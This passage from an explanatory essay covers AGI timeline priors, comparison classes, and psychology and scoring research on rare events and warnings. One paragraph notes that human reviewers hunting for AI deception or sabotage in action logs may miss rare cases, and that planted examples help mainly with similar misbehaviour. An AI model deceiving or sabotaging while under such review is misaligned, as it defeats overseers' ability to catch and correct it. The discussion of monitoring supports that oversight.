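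He then combines the three definitions and reserves some probability for AGI being impossible. He adjusts his starting weights according to how much probability each version of the model assigned to AGI arriving before 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the count | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20%) or 2000 (80%) |
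| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson includes the later start date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000, so one could argue that earlier failures are weak evidence. He set the weights by intuition and expects other people to get different results. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%.

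A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's summary of the work, preferred Laplace's rule. The reader argued that the rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 if AGI is ruled out until 2028, and that the choice between days and years hardly matters after so much time. Davidson replied that the unit stops mattering only once the rule gives a high probability that AGI would already have arrived. He also gave the example of someone who starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise trusts Laplace. By 2020, the failures to build AGI have raised that belief above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If the same person replaces Laplace's starting probability of 1/2 with 1/100, the chance is 6.3%. The lower starting probability gives a higher estimate because it makes the failures weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

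The reader also suspected double counting. Davidson sets f low because AGI is "highly ambitious", but perhaps people know this only because 65 years of work failed to produce it. Davidson answered that automating nearly all labour would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that knowing about the failures may have made his range for f too low.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, raises a more basic objection. The commenter doesn't think it makes sense to talk about a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability. The simple model does have the odd implication that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year. Davidson addresses this by splitting AGI into several independent achievements, all of which researchers must complete. He keeps the chance of success in the first hundred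 years the same, so success in the early years becomes much less likely. For f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The oddity about 1957 therefore doesn't much affect the present estimate, at least if one doesn't assume that many achievements are still missing.

The most serious limitation is that the model, by design, takes no account of what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. In late 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low.

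### What other classes imply

Davidson chose his range for f by looking at four comparison classes. He considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tries to correct for the list's omission of fields that failed. His cautious estimate from this class is 1/300, and his optimistic one is 1/50, which would give a 7.8% chance in the ten years after 2026.

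Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumes that only two such changes have happened in history and, after allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, gets an upper limit of 1/130, or at most 4.8% over the next ten years. He uses another class to check the method. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, and fewer than 0.5 are expected to arrive per decade, then f should be below 1/100. The best data are on famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had been solving about 1 in 170 a year, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

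General-purpose technologies are a looser class with a much higher rate. In a 2005 book, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 of them over about ten thousand years, including the wheel, printing and electricity. Seven belong to the twentieth century, among them the computer and lean production. At seven a century, the chance of at least one in a given decade is about 50%. But because the class includes technologies on the scale of lean production, this is a poor base rate for AI that matches people at most cognitive work. It is a reasonable one for AI becoming an important technology, which few people now dispute.

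Another comparison class is past jumps in the growth rate of the whole economy. The economist Robin Hanson studied these jumps, such as those that came with farming and industry, and counted how many times the economy doubled between them. In a review of forecasts as they stood in late 2022, the research group Epoch AI reported that a model built on his work gives a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. The model measures time in doublings, so the next jump comes sooner if the economy grows faster. It is based on very few past jumps, and it needs a separate assumption that AI would cause the next one.

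Forecasters who extrapolate current trends get much earlier dates. The best-known forecast of this kind in Epoch AI's review is by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative system. She then projected when somebody could afford that much. Her model gave a 47% chance by 2050, compared with 11% from Davidson's. Two years later, her own median estimate had moved from 2052 to 2040.

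A trend is good evidence about its own continuation. If the number of transistors on a chip has doubled regularly for decades, one can predict fairly well when it will pass a given threshold. But nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, so Cotra had to add an argument from biology, which a sceptic can reject while accepting the trend. A forecast based only on past cases has a different weakness, because its prediction for 2050 would be the same whether current systems were brilliant or useless.

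Ambitious research goals seem the best of these classes to start from when judging a claim about AGI. The class includes projects that succeeded, unlike the class of failed AI promises, and it concerns the right kind of achievement, unlike the class of general-purpose technologies. It still leaves a wide range of starting probabilities, so people who agree about the evidence can reach very different conclusions. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of AGI within ten years, someone who started at 2.6% should move to 21%, someone at 5.6% to 37%, and someone at 12% to 58%. Forecasters also have to avoid using the same fact twice, for example by counting the growth in computing power as extra trials and then citing it as new evidence.

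### Whether to stop saying "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) recommends permanently giving up the term "outside view". Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had earlier urged people to use the outside view far more, but then noticed that they were using the term for many things besides its original meaning. His list includes extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods by intuition, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model appears both on this list and on a similar one he made for "inside view".

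Kokotajlo likes comparison classes, and cites Davidson's four as a proper use of them. He objects to people trusting other methods because comparison classes have a good reputation. Evidence that forecasters do better when they count past cases doesn't show that they do better when they distrust whatever sounds weird. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involve a comparison class. He also objects to the idea that people must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thinks this is backwards, since the method works best when there are plenty of past cases.

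One defender of the term "outside view" replied that most items on Kokotajlo's list are special cases of reasoning from comparison classes or statistics. Deferring to a crowd, for example, makes sense if crowds have usually been right about similar questions. A reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay agreed that many of the uses are legitimate, and added that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but nobody gives up those words. Another reader kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between methods that look for patterns and methods that look for mechanisms.

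The reply is right that these methods have something in common, but the practical problem remains. A person who defers to a crowd may have a comparison class in mind, or may just be deferring. We can find out by asking which past cases they mean and how those cases turned out. Much of what people say about AI hype fails this test, because the speaker remembers a few embarrassing predictions but has never counted how many predictions succeeded or failed.

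A loose comparison class can still be useful. Some people have argued that AI recently reached insect-level intelligence, at about the time computers matched the power of an insect's brain, and that human-level AI should therefore arrive when computers match the human brain. The defender of the term pointed out that experts had compared AI to insects before. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* compared the best robots of his day to insects, and in 1998 Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. These earlier claims are a reason to distrust the recent one. But Bostrom's remark may have been a joke, and some of the newer comparisons test AI systems against measured insect behaviour. The defender accepted that the more careful the new work is, the less the old cases count against it.

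## How people judge rare events and warnings

A forecaster can choose a sensible comparison class and still misuse it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people combine base rates with other evidence, how they treat small probabilities, and how false alarms affect their response to later warnings. Most of these studies use questions about lawyers, small gambles, X-rays or tornadoes, so applying their findings to claims about AI takes some care.

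### Base-rate neglect

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

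The first group started with odds of 30 to 70 that a man was an engineer, and the second with odds of 70 to 30. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds for each man should have been 5.4 times the first group's. If the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him about 84%. But the average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

When asked about a man picked at random, with no description, both groups used the base rate correctly and answered 30% and 70%. They were also asked about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability, high motivation and colleagues who liked him. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to give no clue about his job, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the answers should again have been 30% and 70%. But the median answer in both groups was 50%, so even an uninformative description led people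 to ignore the base rate.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge how closely someone resembles a typical engineer and give that resemblance as a probability. They tested this with a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather dull student with a taste for science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to their typical students. A second group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that about three times as many graduate students were in humanities and education. The psychology students also distrusted the kind of personality test behind the sketch, guessing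 that predictions from such tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time.

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argues that psychologists have overstated the evidence that people ignore base rates. According to his review of the literature, people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when they have learned the rates from experience, when they can think of them as counts, and when the base rate is more reliable than the other evidence. He also objects to researchers who use Bayes' rule to mark people wrong without checking whether the rule's assumptions hold or what the people were trying to do. Base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, whereas an experimenter supplies a single correct one. Base rates for AGI have the same problems.

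*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, describes the critique as persuasive but possibly overstated, and defends both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. Koehler is right that "people ignore base rates" is too strong, since even the five-point difference between the engineer groups was statistically significant. But that difference was a small fraction of what Bayes' rule required.

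### Counts instead of percentages

Part of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are presented. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) discusses a breast cancer screening problem. Among women screened at age forty, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but in a 1982 study 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

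The same problem is much easier in counts, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to remember to multiply by it.

Sixty students in Salzburg worked on 15 problems of this kind. They reasoned correctly in 16% of their answers when the numbers were percentages and in 46% when they were counts. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave counts to physicians, 46% of the answers were again correct. In another experiment, with 15 students, about 12% of answers were correct when the problem gave one woman's chance and 11% when it gave a percentage of all women, so that change in wording did not bring a similar improvement.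 The improvement comes from keeping track of actual numbers of people from one population.

Later results are less impressive, as counts help a lot but most people still get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems when given counts, compared with 4% when given percentages.

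Counts are also only as good as the cases behind them. A hospital can count women with cancer, but the base rate for a claim about transformative AI is a guess. Writing the problem as counts helps with the arithmetic but won't correct a bad guess.

### Described and experienced risks

People tend to act as though a small risk were larger than it is when they read about it, and smaller than it is when they learn about it from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested this on 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read a description of two gambles and chose one. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money.

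One of the six problems resembled buying insurance. The students could lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across all six problems, the share of students choosing the option with the better average differed between the groups by a mean of 36 percentage points.

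Small samples explain much of this. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In a problem where one button had a 10% chance of paying 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw it pay. Averaged over the six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This happens even to careful people. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 of them will see it once or never.

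Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents can disagree about a vaccine even when they accept the same risk figure, because doctors also have experience of giving it. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A parent reads that figure on a website. The family's doctor knows it too, but has also vaccinated many children, probably without seeing a seizure.

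The average effect is smaller than the first experiment suggested. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between description and experience was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. When one option was certain, as in the insurance problem, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It was much smaller when both options were risky.

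Small samples were again the largest cause. When people decided how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But some of the gap remained even when people's samples matched the true probabilities, so bad luck in sampling explains only part of it.

### Searching for something rare

Airport screeners and radiologists search thousands of images for something that is almost never there. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images in a laboratory miss a far larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Unlike the guard in Alexander's essay, these people were still looking, and they could take as long as they wanted.

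One possible explanation is that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times start to press the button automatically, and would correct themselves if they could. If so, the effect would be less worrying outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in their normal work. Over nine months, they secretly added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the caseload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, so half the images showed cancer.

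The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed. False alarms were more common in the session, at 27% compared with 20% in normal work, though that difference could be chance.

Some of this caution is sensible, because an unclear spot is usually harmless when cancer is rare. But it makes an all-clear less informative. In the special session, a radiologist gave the all-clear to 12% of the images with cancer and 73% of those without, so an all-clear divided the odds of cancer by about six. In normal work the figures were 30% and 80%, so an all-clear divided the odds by only 2.7.

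The two settings differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since doctors should try harder when they believe the patients are real. A cleaner comparison would require either a laboratory session with thousands of normal mammograms or a clinic where half the patients seemed to have cancer.

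Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, says about 1 in 100 mammograms may show cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer.

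The obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failures, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick whatever looked most like the target did remove the effect, but it came back when somebody then had to decide whether the chosen item was a real target.

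Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays with a known T and pointed it out afterwards, and raised hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment, the students searched for both Ts and Os, and improved more at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. The planted letters seem to work by making that target feel more common. Many countries already require airports to project fake guns and bombs into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor the screeners. Mowshowitz's proposal to dump strange-smelling material near the queen's volcano would be a similar test. Becker's results suggest it would make the volcanologists more alert to strange smells, but perhaps not to other signs of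 an eruption.

### Crying wolf

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter. To test whether this happens, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 in parts of the country with different false-alarm rates (*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, 2009). They found strong statistical evidence that tornadoes kill and injure more people where recent warnings have more often been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

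Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people. Neither the actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the person took protective action. Residents of the southeastern states thought the warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impressions of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

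Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, but had to infer that people had ignored warnings. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, though their answers may differ from what they do when a siren sounds. The survey results still raise a problem for the cry-wolf explanation. If residents don't know whether their county has many false alarms, it is hard to see how the local rate could change their behaviour, unless it affects them without their noticing.

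False alarms moderately reduced trust and compliance in a controlled experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Participants used overnight forecasts to decide whether to salt roads against ice, and some also received a recommendation. With one warning threshold, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and with a lower threshold, 38 of 56 were (68%). Participants who got the extra false alarms trusted the warnings less and were less likely to follow the advice, even though the lower threshold also correctly warned of two more freezing nights (18 instead of 16).

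A briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) says that warnings for hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time, and that openness from the agencies that issue them can reduce scepticism. The evidence from tornadoes is too mixed to say how much less effective the warnings become. Some loss of trust is reasonable. Someone who hears that three in four warnings are false should give the next one about a 25% chance of being right, but would be wrong to treat that chance as close to zero.

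### Percentages or odds

When people have no settled view about a small probability, the wording of the question can largely determine their answer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside a 2022 tournament on the risk of human extinction. The public's estimates of that risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed this result in the full report.

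The reader attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. People asked for a percentage think of numbers between 1 and 99, whereas they usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery. The reader suspected that many people only want to say that extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely". Such a person might answer 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds, a 10,000-fold difference.

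Another reader thought the use of odds affected people's answers less than the list of very unlikely events given as examples, and proposed a test in which both groups see examples, one in percentages and the other in odds. Without such a test, the survey shows that people's answers are unstable but not exactly why.

People's judgments are also unstable on problems that have a correct answer. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second experiment, students solved each problem in three mathematically equivalent versions. On average, a student's highest answer to a problem was 40.5 percentage points above the lowest.

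The reader asked whether experts' estimates of extinction from AI might also be an artefact of using percentages. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller for experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that the effect was a factor of a million. Even if it were only a thousandfold for superforecasters, it would completely change what their estimates mean.

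A poll on extinction that asked the question in only one format is poor evidence of how much risk the public sees. This matters to anyone who wants to use a survey answer as a starting probability.

### Claims about AI

Among these studies, the institute's tournament comes closest to testing whether arguments about AI change people's minds. From June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading each other. Few changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

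Some participants blamed the tournament's format. They had to argue in written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the subject. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The result is therefore only weak evidence that good arguments about AI fail to persuade people. But participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats. They may have had a considered view of how well societies cope with disasters, and part of each estimate may also have come from temperament, regardless of the evidence about AI.

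Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people judge likelihood by resemblance could explain both excitement about AI claims and dismissal of them. A chatbot that talks fluently resembles the thinking machines of films and novels, so someone may conclude that human-level AI is almost here. A forecast that AI will soon threaten human survival resembles a film plot, so the same person may dismiss it as science fiction. In both cases, the person has not asked how often such claims turn out to be true. The original experiments were about people's occupations, so applying the idea to AI claims is a guess.

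The gap between description and experience may matter too. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. Someone who has followed the news for 40 years has a 67% chance of never having seen it. The experiments suggest that this person will prepare too little, while someone who has only read the 1% figure may prepare too much. The gap could be large here, because the event is rare and the choice is between a certain loss now and a possible disaster later. But Hertwig's students sampled from gambles with fixed odds, so they could have corrected their mistake by pressing the buttons more often. AI systems improve every few months, so 40 quiet years are mostly evidence about much weaker systems.

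The prevalence effect seems most likely to carry over, because some work on AI safety closely resembles a radiologist's. Someone may read thousands of records of an AI system's actions, looking for deception or sabotage, and almost never find any. A reviewer who catches nearly everything in a test full of planted examples could still miss much more in ordinary work. Planting examples in ordinary work should help, but probably most with misbehaviour that resembles them.

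The cry-wolf studies are harder to apply to AI forecasts, which come from many people with different records and can take years to be proved wrong. Tornado warnings come from one agency, and people find out within hours whether a tornado came. After false alarms about AI, a listener might lose trust only in the forecasters who were wrong, or in everyone who makes such forecasts. If she loses trust in all of them, she will trust them least when a correct warning comes, because she will have heard the most false alarms by then.

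## Scoring forecasts of events that rarely happen

Someone who has heard many false alarms can score each forecaster, as meteorologists have done since the 1950s, instead of distrusting everyone who raised one. Scores soon separate good forecasters of rain from bad ones, but this takes far longer for an eruption that comes once in a thousand years, and in the meantime the worst forecaster may have the best score.

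### The Brier score and the log score

The two usual scores are penalties, so lower is better. If p is the stated probability and x is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), then:

Brier penalty = (p − x)²

log penalty = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A forecaster's Brier score is her average penalty across her forecasts. If she gives an event a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier penalty is 0.0025 and her log penalty is 0.05. If it does happen, the penalties are 0.90 and 3.0. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit.

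A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a lower penalty by stating a probability other than the one they believe. To check this for the Brier score, suppose the event has a true probability q. The expected penalty is then:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, her expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she states q. The expected log penalty is also lowest at p = q. Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts in this way are called proper. A rule that used the absolute gap between p and the outcome x (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) would not be proper. Someone who believed 5% would expect a penalty of 0.095 for saying 5%, but only 0.05 for saying 0%.

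Seismologists have used an improper scoring rule, a gambling score, to compare earthquake forecasts. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) examined it in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*. The forecasters in effect bet against each other, so each one's score depends on the others' forecasts. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting 0%.

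### A thousand years of one volcano

Suppose a volcano erupts once in 1,000 years. One adviser puts the chance of an eruption at 0.1% every year. A second, careful adviser says 5% in 20 suspicious years, one of which has the eruption, and 0% in the other 980. A third always says 0%.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 0.000999 | 7.9 |
| 5% in 20 suspicious years, otherwise 0% | 0.000950 | 4.0 |
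| 0% every year | 0.001000 | infinite |

The careful adviser is far more useful than the others, because the queen could evacuate the island in just the 20 years when that adviser forecast a 5% chance of eruption. But the careful adviser's Brier score is only 5% better than theirs. The Brier penalty depends on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, and in the year of the eruption, a forecast of 5% is almost as far from 100% as a forecast of 0.1% is. The log penalty depends on ratios, and the careful adviser's probability for that year was 50 times the 0.1% adviser's. This accounts for nearly all of the difference between their total log penalties of 4.0 and 7.9.

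The difference between two log scores is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Here the difference is 3.94, so the thousand-year record is about 51 times as probable under the careful adviser's probabilities as under a constant 0.1% chance each year. That is strong evidence, but it rests on a single eruption. Someone who chose 20 of the thousand years at random would have a 2% chance of including the eruption year, so among fifty such guessers the queen should expect one to get the same score.

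The careful adviser also took a risk by saying 0% in 980 of the years, because an eruption in any of them would have made her log penalty infinite. Saying 0.01% in those years would have added only 0.1 to her total penalty.

Before the eruption, the scores rank the advisers from worst to best. After 500 quiet years, ten of them suspicious, the best adviser's total Brier penalty is fifty times that of the adviser who always says 0.1%, and her log penalty is slightly higher, at 0.51 against 0.50. The adviser who says 0% has a perfect score on both. The chance of 500 quiet years is 61%, as before, so a queen who ranks her advisers after 500 years will probably put the best one last.

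### Jewson's objection to the Brier score

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using it. He imagines an event that happens one time in ten, with one forecaster who always gives it a probability of 0 and another who always says 1/4. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the forecaster who says 0 wins. Jewson thinks this is plainly wrong, because the forecast of 0 fails completely whenever the event happens, while 1/4 is reasonable but somewhat too high. The same happens with a true rate of 1/1,000 and forecasts of 0 and 1/400.

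The Brier score is still proper, because a forecaster who said 1/10, the true probability, would score 0.09 and beat the forecasters who said 0 and 1/4. Propriety guarantees that the true probability scores best, but it doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank. The Brier score ranks them by their distance from the true probability, so 0 beats 1/4 because it is closer to 1/10.

This defence is correct, but Jewson's objection still matters in practice because nobody knows the true probability of a rare event. Serafini and colleagues point out that for any true rate below one half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast of more than twice the rate. If the volcano's true yearly risk is 0.1%, someone who forecasts 0.3% can therefore expect a worse score than someone who says it will never erupt.

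Jewson would replace the Brier score with the likelihood, which is the probability a forecaster gave to everything that happened. This ranks forecasters in the same order as the log score. It favours a forecast of 1/4 over a forecast of 0 only in samples where the event occurs, not in every sample, as he writes. There is a 35% chance that the event doesn't occur in ten trials, in which case the forecast of 0 does better on likelihood too.

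The log score can also depend too much on one forecast. A person who makes a thousand good forecasts and then gives 0% to something that happens scores worse than someone who said 50% every time. Serafini and colleagues lean towards the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in a system that broadcasts alarms, and consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

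### The forecaster's dilemma

Most people who judge public experts wait for a disaster and then ask who predicted it, instead of calculating either score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if only disasters count, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. A queen who looked only at the year of the eruption would give a perfect score to an adviser who said 100% every year.

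Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance, which still left two-thirds of the variance unpredictable. Another forecaster knew only the overall bell curve and so always predicted 0. An "extremist" had the ideal forecaster's information but added 2.5 to every prediction. Lerch and colleagues scored the single-number predictions by squared error and the full probability forecasts by a version of the log score for continuous quantities.

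| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, top 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all outcomes but the best score on the top 5%. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, briefly derives this effect. An ideal forecast is the average of everything that might happen, given what the forecaster knows. Keeping only the highest outcomes raises their average but doesn't change the forecast, so the forecast now looks too low. The effect is large only when outcomes are hard to predict. When they are nearly predictable, the ideal forecaster scores best even on the extremes.

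Lerch and colleagues compared four models of the American economy on data from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best scores for economic growth over all quarters scored worse than a simpler one on the 10% of quarters with the lowest growth. Scored only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

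Meteorologists are having a similar argument about AI weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics model generally did best when judged only on records that occurred, missing 47% of heat records while the AI model Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that the physics model predicted did not occur, compared with 29% of Aurora's. The AI models generally did better on a score that also counts false alarms. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss. Biegert and colleagues found that the models had roughly the same information about extremes and differed mostly in how readily they forecast them.

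### People who foresaw the crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues list headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". Judging forecasts only after a disaster can also hurt the forecasters who missed it. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and a court later sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate that a forecasting model, run a few days before the earthquake, would have put the chance of a large one nearby at about 1 in 1,000, and one earthquake can't show that this figure was wrong.

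Having predicted a crisis can even be a bad sign about a forecaster. Suppose 10 out of 100 economists predict a crisis every year, and each of the other 90 has a 5% chance of predicting the next crisis. After it happens, about 15 economists can say they predicted it, and 10 of them predict one every year.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derive this result from a formal model and report that two laboratory experiments are consistent with it. They also examined economic forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the experts who had won by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the whole period. This finding fits the model, though three years is a short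 record.

Some people who foresee a crisis are good forecasters. Lerch and colleagues recommend using every available case, and explain that it is safe to select cases by what the forecaster said, but not by what happened. For someone famous for predicting a crash, this means finding all the times she predicted one and counting how many were followed by a crash.

In the simulation, the ideal forecaster came first again under proper scores that give extra weight to extremes but still count false alarms. But if no extreme event occurs in the sample, such a score favours whoever gave one the lowest probability, as in the volcano's 500 quiet years.

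### How much data it takes

Serafini and colleagues calculated how often a proper score can distinguish between two earthquake forecasts. They imagined 10,000 cells, each covering a small area and a range of magnitudes over a fixed period. Each cell had a true 0.1% chance of an earthquake, so about ten cells should have one. One forecast gave the true probability, and the other gave a third of it. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

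The Brier score produced no winner in 79% of cases, and the log score produced none in 70%. The better forecast won nearly all the rest. So even with about ten events, the scores usually couldn't separate forecasts that differed by a factor of three. Collecting the same amount of data for a single volcano with a yearly risk of 0.1% would take 10,000 years.

Even forecasts of events that happen every four years take a long time to judge. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that there isn't enough data to tell whether election forecasters have any skill.

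### Calibration in the tail

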